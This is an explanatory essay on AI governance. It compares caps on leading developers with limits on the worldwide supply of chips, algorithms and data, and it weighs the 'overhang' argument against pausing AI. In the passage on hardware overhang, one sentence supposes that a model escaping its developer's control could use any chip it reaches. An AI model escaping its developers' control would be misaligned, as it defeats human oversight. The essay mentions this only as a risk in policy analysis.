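# Limiting the worldwide supply of AI compute, algorithms and data

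## What AI capability is built from, and who has it

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the worldwide supply of compute (the chips in data centres), algorithms (the methods that researchers know) and data (the text, images and other material that models learn from). These limits would affect everyone who builds AI, while most proposals to slow AI target only the handful of companies that train the most capable systems.

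A government could forbid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others to train any model above a certain size. Smaller companies, foreign laboratories and universities would carry on as before, with more chips and better methods every year. With enough allies, the government could instead limit how many AI chips are made worldwide, which would leave everyone with less to work with, including the largest companies. How much these two policies differ depends partly on who holds the inputs now. The leading developers hold less than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-resourced developers probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing power.

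### The three inputs

Policy writers call data, algorithms and compute the AI triad, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from this triad. Compute is computing power, which in practice means specialised chips running in data centres. Algorithms cover a model's design and training procedure. Data is what the model is trained on. Skilled people produce and combine all three, but talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control it.

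Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training is the computation that produces a finished model, and researchers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Before that, developers run experiments in which they test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Inference means running the finished model. One chatbot answer uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular product has many users, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took most of the world's AI compute. The split can differ at a single leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to inference and half to research and development.

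The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a fairly small share of the compute spending on research and development. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, the figure was 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. These figures cover only three companies, and they measure shares of money. The final run's share of actual computing operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. Still, a legal ceiling on the size of a single training run would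 not restrict most of this spending, provided each experiment stayed under the ceiling.

A follower can save some of that money by learning from the leaders which ideas work, but apparently not most of it. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far fewer resources than the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

Developers can also move chips from one job to another. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that a laboratory could keep making its training runs five times larger each year for another year or two, even if its total stock of chips grew more slowly, by giving training a bigger share of them. A limit on the number of chips therefore may not affect the largest models right away.

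### Effective compute

More chips and better methods can substitute for each other, and researchers put them on one scale by multiplying them:

*Effective compute = C × A*

Here *C* is physical compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has fallen since some starting date. If a developer gets 10 times as many chips and its methods become 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 10 × 3 = 30 times the original. It can then reach a level of capability that would have taken 30 times the original chips with the old methods.

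If a law had frozen the developer's chips, better algorithms would still have tripled its effective compute. Effective compute would have grown tenfold if the law had somehow frozen the algorithms instead. To prevent any growth, the law would have had to cut the developer's chips to a third as the methods improved. Any fixed limit on hardware therefore allows more effective compute as algorithms improve, which is why Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the weaknesses of governing AI through compute.

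As researchers usually measure it, the *A* in the formula covers both algorithms and data, so a limit on data would slow its growth too. In a newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI estimates that *A* grows severalfold each year, with very wide uncertainty, and argues that much of this growth may come from better data rather than better algorithms. One way to get better data is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model it copied and needed about 3 percent of the training compute.

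*C* and *A* are not independent either. The same essay describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a developer confined to small training runs gains less from the same published idea, so limiting chips also reduces the gains from better algorithms. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the compute used to train modern models, and Epoch AI itself is wary of relying on one paper. Researchers also need chips to find out which new methods work. Limiting one factor therefore still lets the other grow, but probably more slowly than it otherwise would.

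### Frontier and baseline

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the few developers who build them. The baseline is the compute, algorithms and data that many actors can obtain and use at that time. The literature has no settled name for policies aimed at the baseline. Sastry and colleagues come close with "changing the overall pace of AI progress", one item in a list of ways to steer the allocation of compute, though they stress that they disagree among themselves about which items would be desirable. "Baseline cap" is a convenient shorthand for any such policy, but not an established term.

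According to Epoch AI, a cloud customer in 2025 could rent hundreds or low thousands of chips at a few days' notice. With a budget in the tens of millions of dollars, that was enough for a training run on the order of 10^24 FLOP, roughly the class of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. The largest training run of known size, also according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a few hundred times more. As recently as February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above 10^26 FLOP.

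Grok 4 dates from 2025, and little information has been available on how closed models are trained since early that year, so the true frontier in late 2026 is very likely higher. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and by Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Training runs have grown partly because computation became cheaper and partly because developers spent more. Over the 13 years to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years.

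### The world's chips

AI chips differ so much in computing power that their number alone is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Delivered chips take a quarter or two to install, so between 12 and 16 million were probably running at that point. For most of the underlying estimates, the high end of the uncertainty range is about twice the low end.

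An H100 performs around 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 30 percent of that. At that rate, 16 million H100s could do all the computation for Grok 4's training in roughly 29 hours, and 12 million could do it in about 39. Nobody could link chips scattered over so many sites into a single run, but in principle the stock could do the work of more than two hundred such runs a year. A rule that restricted only training would leave all of this hardware in place, hence the worry about an overhang, meaning capability that someone could gain quickly from inputs that already exist.

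Epoch AI estimates the compute that five American developers were using in December 2025 as follows.

| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the running stock if the stock is 16 million and 51 percent if it is 12 million, so the share is probably under half.

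Not all of the remaining compute should be counted as baseline. Some of it goes to smaller language-model companies and to people running downloadable models, but some ranks advertisements and posts inside Meta and is unavailable to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips rather than own them. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The distribution by country is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

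The leading developers' share of the world's compute is probably rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. A limit on the leaders would then cover much the same hardware as a limit on all chips. The exercise, which Epoch AI calls naive, assumes growth that the chip industry may be unable to supply.

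### Stock, production and growth

All of these totals are stocks, the chips in existence at a given moment, and limiting a stock works quite differently from limiting the flow of new chips. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year were less than a year old. If governments had frozen sales at the 2025 rate, the stock would still have reached about 33 million at the end of 2026 and 47 million at the end of 2027 (ignoring chips that wear out). If they had banned production outright, the existing 20 million would have remained, and AI chips generally last for several years.

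The computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, though this is slower than the roughly sixfold pace Epoch AI gives for 2023. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the computing capacity the industry had sold up to the end of 2025.

Lawmakers would also have to choose between limiting the total stock of compute and limiting its growth. A limit on the total might permanently cap the world's stock at 50 million H100-equivalents. A limit on growth might let the stock double each year when it would otherwise triple. Starting from 20 million, the difference would be mild after one year (40 million instead of 60 million) but much larger after three (160 million instead of 540 million). But a stock that doubles every year has no upper bound, so a growth limit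 would delay the arrival of any given amount of compute without settling how much is too much.

### Why most proposals start with chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is better suited to regulation than algorithms or data, because it can be detected, measured and withheld from particular users, and because few companies can make the chips.

Large AI installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building may cover several football fields. Some sites could still be underground or inside other factories. A government that finds a data centre learns where computing capacity is but not what the chips are computing. That information is enough to limit total capacity but not particular uses.

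Compute is excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess or rent it, whoever holds it can disconnect a user, and two users can't use the same computing power at the same time. The main weakness in this control is that chips can be diverted to prohibited buyers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

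Chips are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and look up their specifications. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. It depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls, has its own manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Of the four points, this concentration is the strongest for limiting the world total, because a rule that binds a few factories affects every buyer downstream.

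Algorithms and data do much worse on these tests. Once someone has downloaded a paper or dataset, copying it costs almost nothing, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Copyright, contracts and criminal law give some protection, but they work poorly across borders, and Sastry and colleagues worry that they mostly bind people who obey the law anyway. Outside observers also struggle to tell which algorithm a data centre is running. Control is possible mainly while a method or dataset is still private. Sastry and colleagues expected frontier companies to grow more secretive about their methods, which would slow the spread of ideas without any law, though the ideas could still be stolen.

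## What an overhang is, and whether a pause creates one

Opponents of pausing AI development often argue that a pause would create an overhang. They say chips, methods and data would keep improving while the law barred developers from using them, and that the sudden jump after the pause would be more dangerous than steady progress. This argument is much stronger against a limit on training than against a limit on the supply of chips, because limiting supply leaves fewer chips to accumulate.

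### Kinds of overhang

The word has no agreed meaning. The author of *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, asked some friends to define it and got several different answers. The post suggests using it for the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay for a research group that studies the future of AI, adopts almost the same definition and proposes orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, as the unit. As a formula:

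*Overhang = log₁₀ (C_possible / C_actual)*

*C_possible* is the compute of the largest training run a developer could quickly start if it wanted to and the law allowed it. *C_actual* is the compute of the largest run it actually carries out. A developer that trains at 10^26 FLOP but could soon train at 10^28 has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

An older sense of "overhang" concerns chips for running a finished model. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone first develops the software, so the first such system soon becomes many. This can happen because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. One reader of Stein-Perlman's essay guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that about 8 can run it, so the training cluster alone could run 1,250 copies. The same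 reader points out that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine but the compute needed to run it by only three, so the gap grows with model size. A ceiling on training does not limit the chips available for running models, so a model that escaped its developer's control could potentially use any chip it could reach.

Algorithms can also lie unused, when researchers know a better method but have not yet trained a large model with it. A LessWrong glossary entry, *Computing Overhang*, also includes new algorithms that suddenly use existing computers far more efficiently. That broader sense is hard to apply to methods nobody has found yet, because with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough for human-level AI. The claim that "enough hardware already exists" therefore means little until someone specifies the methods.

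*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, vast amounts of unused digital text were available for training, and factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. No pause caused this overhang. AI developers drew on the text and the factories, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. By the spring of 2026, the overhang had turned into a shortage, and rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips were rising. Few AI chips can be idle in such a market, so today's training overhang consists mainly of chips running existing models that developers could switch to training.

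### The argument against pausing

The argument needs four premises:

1. Inputs that developers may not use keep accumulating during the pause.
2. The pause ends suddenly, or somebody evades it.
3. Developers can then quickly reach the capability they would have had without the pause.
4. Getting there in a rush is more dangerous than getting there steadily.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, the fullest reply to the overhang argument, separates the claim that a pause does net harm from the weaker claim that it helps less than it seems to. The weaker claim requires only partial catch-up after the pause, while the stronger one requires a rebound so fast that safety researchers end up with less useful time than they would have had without a pause.

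### What accumulates

Suppose governments ban training runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4's, for four years. (Draft treaties contain similar ceilings.) They don't limit chip production, and the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025. After four years the stock is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as large. If the leading developers still hold the same share of it and use the same share of their chips for training, they can train with 81 times as much compute when the ceiling ends. The table compares this with two policies that also limit the stock.

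| Yearly growth of the stock | Stock after four years | Largest run when the ceiling ends | Overhang, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.9 |
| 1.4-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.6 |
| None (frozen) | unchanged | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0 |

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so an 81-fold jump equals about 2.7 years of ordinary growth, and the roughly fourfold jump in the second row equals less than one year. Stein-Perlman therefore thinks it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI creates an overhang, and gives policies that raise the cost of compute as a clear exception to that claim.

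The zero in the last row doesn't count an overhang that exists from the first day of the pause. Even with a frozen stock of chips, developers could take chips away from customers when the ceiling ended and put them all into one enormous training run. A freeze keeps this overhang from growing. In the first row, by contrast, the world could also run 81 times as many copies of any existing model.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* holds that a pause on training bigger models would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress, including chip research, chip production and new recruits to the field. Growth in the stock of AI computing power depends heavily on spending. Epoch AI estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending grows about 70 percent a year, while AI chips have historically become only about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If spending on chips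 stayed at its 2025 level for four years and only the chips improved, the stock would grow about sixfold instead of 81-fold.

A commenter on the post objects that chips have other buyers, and that demand for running existing models will continue to increase. Later events support this objection. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a ceiling on training would not have stopped it from selling access to the models it already had. So the stock of chips would probably keep growing quickly under a ceiling that covers only training. The post's argument would be much stronger for a pause that also restricted deployment.

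The same commenter calculates that a three-year pause would permit a jump of about 32,000-fold: 64-fold from better chips, 64-fold from better algorithms and 8-fold from bigger budgets. This is far too high. The chip factor assumes three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last, but the computation a dollar buys has been doubling only every two to two and a half years, which gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 over three years. The commenter also expects the pause to cap only the largest training runs, in which case most of the algorithm factor shouldn't be counted in the jump.

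Developers would use better algorithms during such a pause. Say that algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. Under the training-run ceiling, each new permitted model uses the latest methods, so effective compute rises 81-fold over the four years, but steadily, and people see the results as they come. When the ceiling ends, only the 81-fold jump from chips arrives suddenly. Now suppose the law forbids developers to use new methods while researchers go on finding them. The end of the pause then releases both factors together, 81 × 81 = 6,561. Progress that developers adopt as they go is not stored up, while progress that the law withholds from them is. (Methods that work best at large scale fall in between. Developers can adopt them under the ceiling but get their full benefit only once it is gone.)

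*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes overhangs of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and concludes that shrinking any one of them enlarges the others. Pausing software progress, for instance, could make the eventual takeoff much faster if powerful AI is close. People who compare a large stock of chips to dry tinder worry about this. A freeze on chips would likewise leave investors with unspent money, but turning money into compute takes a long time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, and its examples of gigawatt-scale data centres take between two and five. The definition above requires that developers can scale up quickly, so unspent money creates much less of an overhang than finished data centres do.

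### How pauses end

Stein-Perlman observes that if a limit is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it is irrelevant. The danger is that the limit ends abruptly. A law may expire on a fixed date, or a court may strike it down. A government alarmed by a rival's progress, as the United States was by the launch of Sputnik, may also repeal it.

Jeffrey Heninger thinks a complete and sudden repeal is unlikely because the coalition that was strong enough to pass a temporary ban still exists when the ban nears its end. By then, it is defending the status quo against an industry the ban has weakened. He gives the example of recombinant DNA. The American National Academy of Sciences enacted a temporary ban on experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced it after the Asilomar conference of 1975. Governments have since relaxed some of those rules, but the field is still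 more tightly regulated than before the ban.

Lawmakers can also plan to end a pause gradually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long moratorium during which more AI activities are permitted as people understand the systems better. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling that rises gradually. In the 81-fold example, suppose that after four years the ceiling starts to rise fivefold a year, the old pace of frontier training, while the stock keeps tripling. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 5/3 each year and takes more than eight years to close, so developers never get a sudden jump in the compute they can use.

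All this assumes that governments can keep to the schedule, and a growing overhang makes that harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Compute in the model doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so a secret project begun in month 24 needs only 5.74 months, which leaves the leader less time to detect the breach and respond. Under Gan's assumptions about costs and payoffs, the agreement remains worth keeping for both sides until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start.

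Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. But the first two premises are linked whatever the numbers are, because the faster unused compute accumulates, the more a country can gain by cheating. If the two countries also froze their chip stocks, accumulating compute would no longer shorten the time needed for a breakout.

### Catching up

Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the catch-up model, the available inputs determine an underlying curve of progress, and a developer returns to that curve as soon as it is allowed to. In the other model, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a four-year pause delays every later system by four years. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two but says he doesn't know where.

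Which model is right depends on how good a GPT-4-sized training run would have been in 2018. If it would have produced something close to GPT-4, capability depends almost entirely on compute and the catch-up model is about right. If it would have been mostly a waste, developers need the intermediate steps. Stein-Perlman thinks iteration clearly matters, since a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, but he can't say how much better.

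Full catch-up after a pause is also less likely because a pause interrupts the ways that AI progress speeds up further progress. Better models help researchers work faster and bring in revenue for the next round of chips, and people who use them generate data. A ceiling on training interrupts these feedbacks only partly, because existing models stay on sale and improved small ones keep appearing.

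In another of Gan's models, a developer partly catches up after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) follows a developer from the point where AI can automate software engineering to the point where it surpasses top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, and compute quadruples in a year. If the developer pauses for a year at the start, it resumes with four times the compute and does research twice as fast. Under the model's equations, the 18-month stretch then takes about 11 months. The developer reaches the final milestone about 23 months after the start instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays it by only about 5 months.

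Gan assumed the square root and did not estimate it from data. If research speed depended less on compute, the outcome would be closer to progress resuming at its old rate.

### Overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger found no good historical example of an overhang. He searched a database of 135 technologies and 21 earlier case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs altogether. He was looking for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the pause.

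The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and apart from a new record in 1947 it didn't properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed the jet engine for aircraft. The first jet-powered record car arrived that year, and records rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Very few people were trying, and the most expensive cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have built a jet car sooner.

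Progress in fibre-optic cables has the shape on a graph that an overhang would produce, including the return to trend, but the cause was internal to the technology. The next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier ones had needed one. Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He found no usable data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

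Nuclear power is a more unusual case because the restrictions never ended. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. Heninger estimates that extrapolating the 1960s trend to the present would instead imply a cut by a factor of a million. He admits that the trend probably would not have lasted that long in any case, and he fitted it to only four years of data.

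The case most like an AI treaty comes from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. The great powers agreed to limit their battleships at the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in 1921, and the treaty system lapsed in 1936. The commenter points out that naval aircraft kept improving while shipbuilding was slow, and that the United States then built carriers very quickly. By the commenter's calculation, which counts a small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one, American carrier strength rose about eightfold during the Second World War.

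Heninger looked into this and consulted a naval specialist. The available tonnage figures show something like an overhang for the United States, perhaps for Italy, and for none of the other great powers. But they mix warships with support vessels and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places, and he found no dataset for the period accurate to even a factor of two. Another participant objects that the United States built the carriers because of the war, not because the treaty ended, and that any war with Japan would have led it to build a great many ships. This seems right. A fleet's size mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend, so even perfect tonnage figures would be poor evidence about technological catch-up.

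Heninger concludes that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if the pause ended at all. His search supports only the weaker conclusion that there is evidence against treating full catch-up as the normal outcome. Most of the technologies behind his several hundred graphs never underwent a pause with an outside cause, so they couldn't have shown an overhang. Only a handful did and later had the restriction lifted, and one of those showed partial catch-up. AI may also differ from other technologies. As a reader objected on the AI Impacts blog, many technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

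### Whether a late jump is more dangerous

Some people worry about a sudden jump in capabilities because it would leave less time to work with powerful models. Safety researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments and auditors adapt to what they can see. If two years of progress arrived in a few months, all of them would lose time when it would be most useful.

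*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that even if this is true, a pause would shorten the last stage of development only if the jump were very fast. People who expect that stage to be the most instructive often expect it to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years, so developers would have to use up the overhang within months or at most about a year. The post considers this unlikely because so many steps have to happen one after another.

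In Gan's scenario, the pause gives safety researchers 12 extra months with weaker models but shortens the final stretch from 18 months to about 11, so they lose roughly 7 months with stronger ones. The pause helps on balance if what they learn early carries over to later systems. Gan assumes this in the main scenario, where a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. If researchers can learn little until the stronger models exist, the pause does harm. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

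Some people with the same worry would instead advance AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems always needed most of the world's chips and no breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of copies. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls this proposal suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. Smooth progress is of little use if AI reaches a dangerous level before anyone can handle it. For someone who thinks AI could reach that level within the next four years, a four-year pause gains time even if a jump follows.

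## How slowing the baseline differs from slowing the frontier

A frontier cap limits only the leading developers or the most capable models. A tight enough baseline cap would slow those developers too, so the two policies might feel much the same to people at a leading company. But they affect the gap between that company and its followers differently.

| | Frontier cap | Baseline cap |
|---|---|---|
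| Whom it binds | A few leading developers, often in one country | Everyone who needs the limited input, leaders included |
| The leaders' lead | Shrinks as followers catch up | Stays about the same in compute and grows in years |
| When less careful developers reach a dangerous level | On the old schedule, or later if they relied on copying the leaders | Later |
| How fast progress resumes afterwards | Possibly very fast, because chips and methods kept accumulating | Closer to the old rate, from a lower starting point |
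| What safety research loses | Stronger models to study | Cheap compute |

A law can define the frontier by naming companies or by setting a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold binds more developers every year, because chips get cheaper and more companies can afford runs of that size. In an essay for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman points out that national rules favour developers outside the country, and that very strict American rules could lose most of their effect by pushing the leading laboratories to leave or making them irrelevant. A limit on chip production affects foreign developers whether or not their governments agree, because so few factories make the chips. It also affects people who pose no danger, such as university researchers and companies that run small models.

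### Two developers and a dangerous capability

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms. The leading developer can train with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^26. Effective compute grows 9-fold a year for both, as it would if chips and algorithmic efficiency each tripled. (The numbers are illustrative.) A developer whose effective compute starts at *E* and grows *g*-fold a year reaches the dangerous level *D* after *T* years:

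*T = log(D / E) / log(g)*

The leader needs about 1.05 years (log 10 / log 9) and the follower about 2.1 years (log 100 / log 9). The table compares this case with three policies.

| Policy | Leader arrives (years) | Follower arrives (years) | Time before anyone arrives (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.05 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Freeze the leader | Not during the freeze | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Slow both to 2.25-fold a year | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
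| Freeze the leader and slow the follower | Not during the freeze | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Freezing only the leader delays the dangerous level by about one year. The follower catches up after 1.05 years and reaches the dangerous level first, after 2.1 years. If the leader was the more careful of the two, the less careful developer is now the first to take the most dangerous step.

Slowing both developers delays the first arrival of the capability by about 1.8 years. The leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower, but tenfold growth now takes 2.8 years instead of 1.05. The leader therefore has the capability for 2.8 years before the follower does, leaving time to study it and prepare defences.

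The two policies together gain about 4.6 years, much more than the 1.05 and 1.8 years they gain separately. A frontier freeze lasts only until followers close the gap, and slower growth means they take longer to close it.

### What the result depends on

Freezing the leader delays the first arrival at the dangerous level by one year, however far away that level is, because the delay depends only on the size of the lead and the follower's speed. Slowing everyone delays it longer the farther away that level is. If the dangerous level were 10^30 FLOP, the slowdown would delay the first arrival by 5.4 years. If it were twice the leader's present level, the delay would be about half a year. With these growth rates, the freeze gains more time than the slowdown whenever the leader is within a factor of about four of the dangerous level. People who think dangerous systems are very close therefore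 have a reason to start by freezing the leaders.

The size of the lead matters just as much. If the leader is ahead by a factor of two instead of ten, freezing it gains less than four months.

The example also assumes that the follower's growth doesn't depend on the leader, which is probably its weakest assumption. A follower that learns mainly by copying would slow down once there was nothing new to copy. If its growth fell from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, it would arrive after 4.2 years, and the freeze would gain about three years instead of one. Investors and researchers might also move from the frozen leader to the follower. If that raised its growth to 15-fold a year, the follower would arrive after 1.7 years.

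Holding growth to 2.25-fold a year takes more than a limit on hardware, because chips and algorithmic efficiency must each grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If governments froze everyone's chips but algorithms continued to triple in efficiency each year, the leader would arrive in 2.1 years and the follower in 4.2. The first arrival would be no later than under a freeze on the leader alone, but the leader would still arrive first, about two years before the follower.

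Under a worldwide ceiling of 10^27 physical FLOP per training run, better algorithms alone bring the leader to the dangerous level in 2.1 years. The follower's chips keep tripling in the meantime, so it reaches the ceiling just as the leader reaches the dangerous level. If the follower has the same algorithms, both reach that level together. Stein-Perlman warns that capping training compute can use up the leading laboratories' lead.

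A limit on the world's chips would also not necessarily slow everyone equally, because the richest buyer can outbid the others when chips are scarce. If the leader's effective compute still grew 3-fold a year and the follower's only 1.5-fold, the leader would arrive after 2.1 years and the follower after more than 11. So whether a baseline cap mostly delays the danger or mostly concentrates power depends on who gets the remaining chips.

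### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why followers keep approaching any fixed level of capability even when they spend no more money. Their model starts from dollars:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *i* is the money a developer invests in training compute. The function *f_h* turns dollars into computing operations, and *f_a* turns operations into performance *p*. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions improve over time.

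The improvement has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys higher performance each year, so the developers who spend most move further ahead in absolute terms. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these developers usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that smaller companies and eventually individuals can reproduce them later.

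The basic model holds everyone's budget constant, but the leaders' budgets have grown fastest, which widens their lead. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. In some fields performance hits a ceiling, so the leaders can't improve much further while followers continue to catch up. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now hardly improves it.

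A frontier cap suppresses the performance effect for the leaders but not the access effect for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause by frontier developers is likely to work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. The longer the pause lasts, the more actors can afford to develop that capability, and stopping them would require global coordination and strict oversight of compute. Pilz and colleagues add that even these measures may not achieve full control. A baseline cap slows the access effect directly, because cheaper chips and better algorithms drive it.

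The leaders' advantage can also help with defence, since a company with the strongest model could find and repair software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This favours policies that keep the leaders well ahead, but only where defence is feasible. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it is feasible in parts of biotechnology, where even a better model may not quickly find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model's help. In such fields, delaying the first model with a dangerous capability is worth much more than lengthening the leaders' lead.

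### How frontier work becomes baseline

Followers can get much of the leaders' work without repeating it. They used to get it mainly from published research. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. By then, according to Pilz and colleagues, improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies. Competitors can also distil a leading model, and a state or rival company may steal it.

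Releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, is the fastest way to spread its capabilities. Someone who downloads a model that took 10^28 FLOP to train gets those capabilities without owning a training cluster. No later policy can recall the downloaded weights, although a limit on chips would restrict how many copies people could run.

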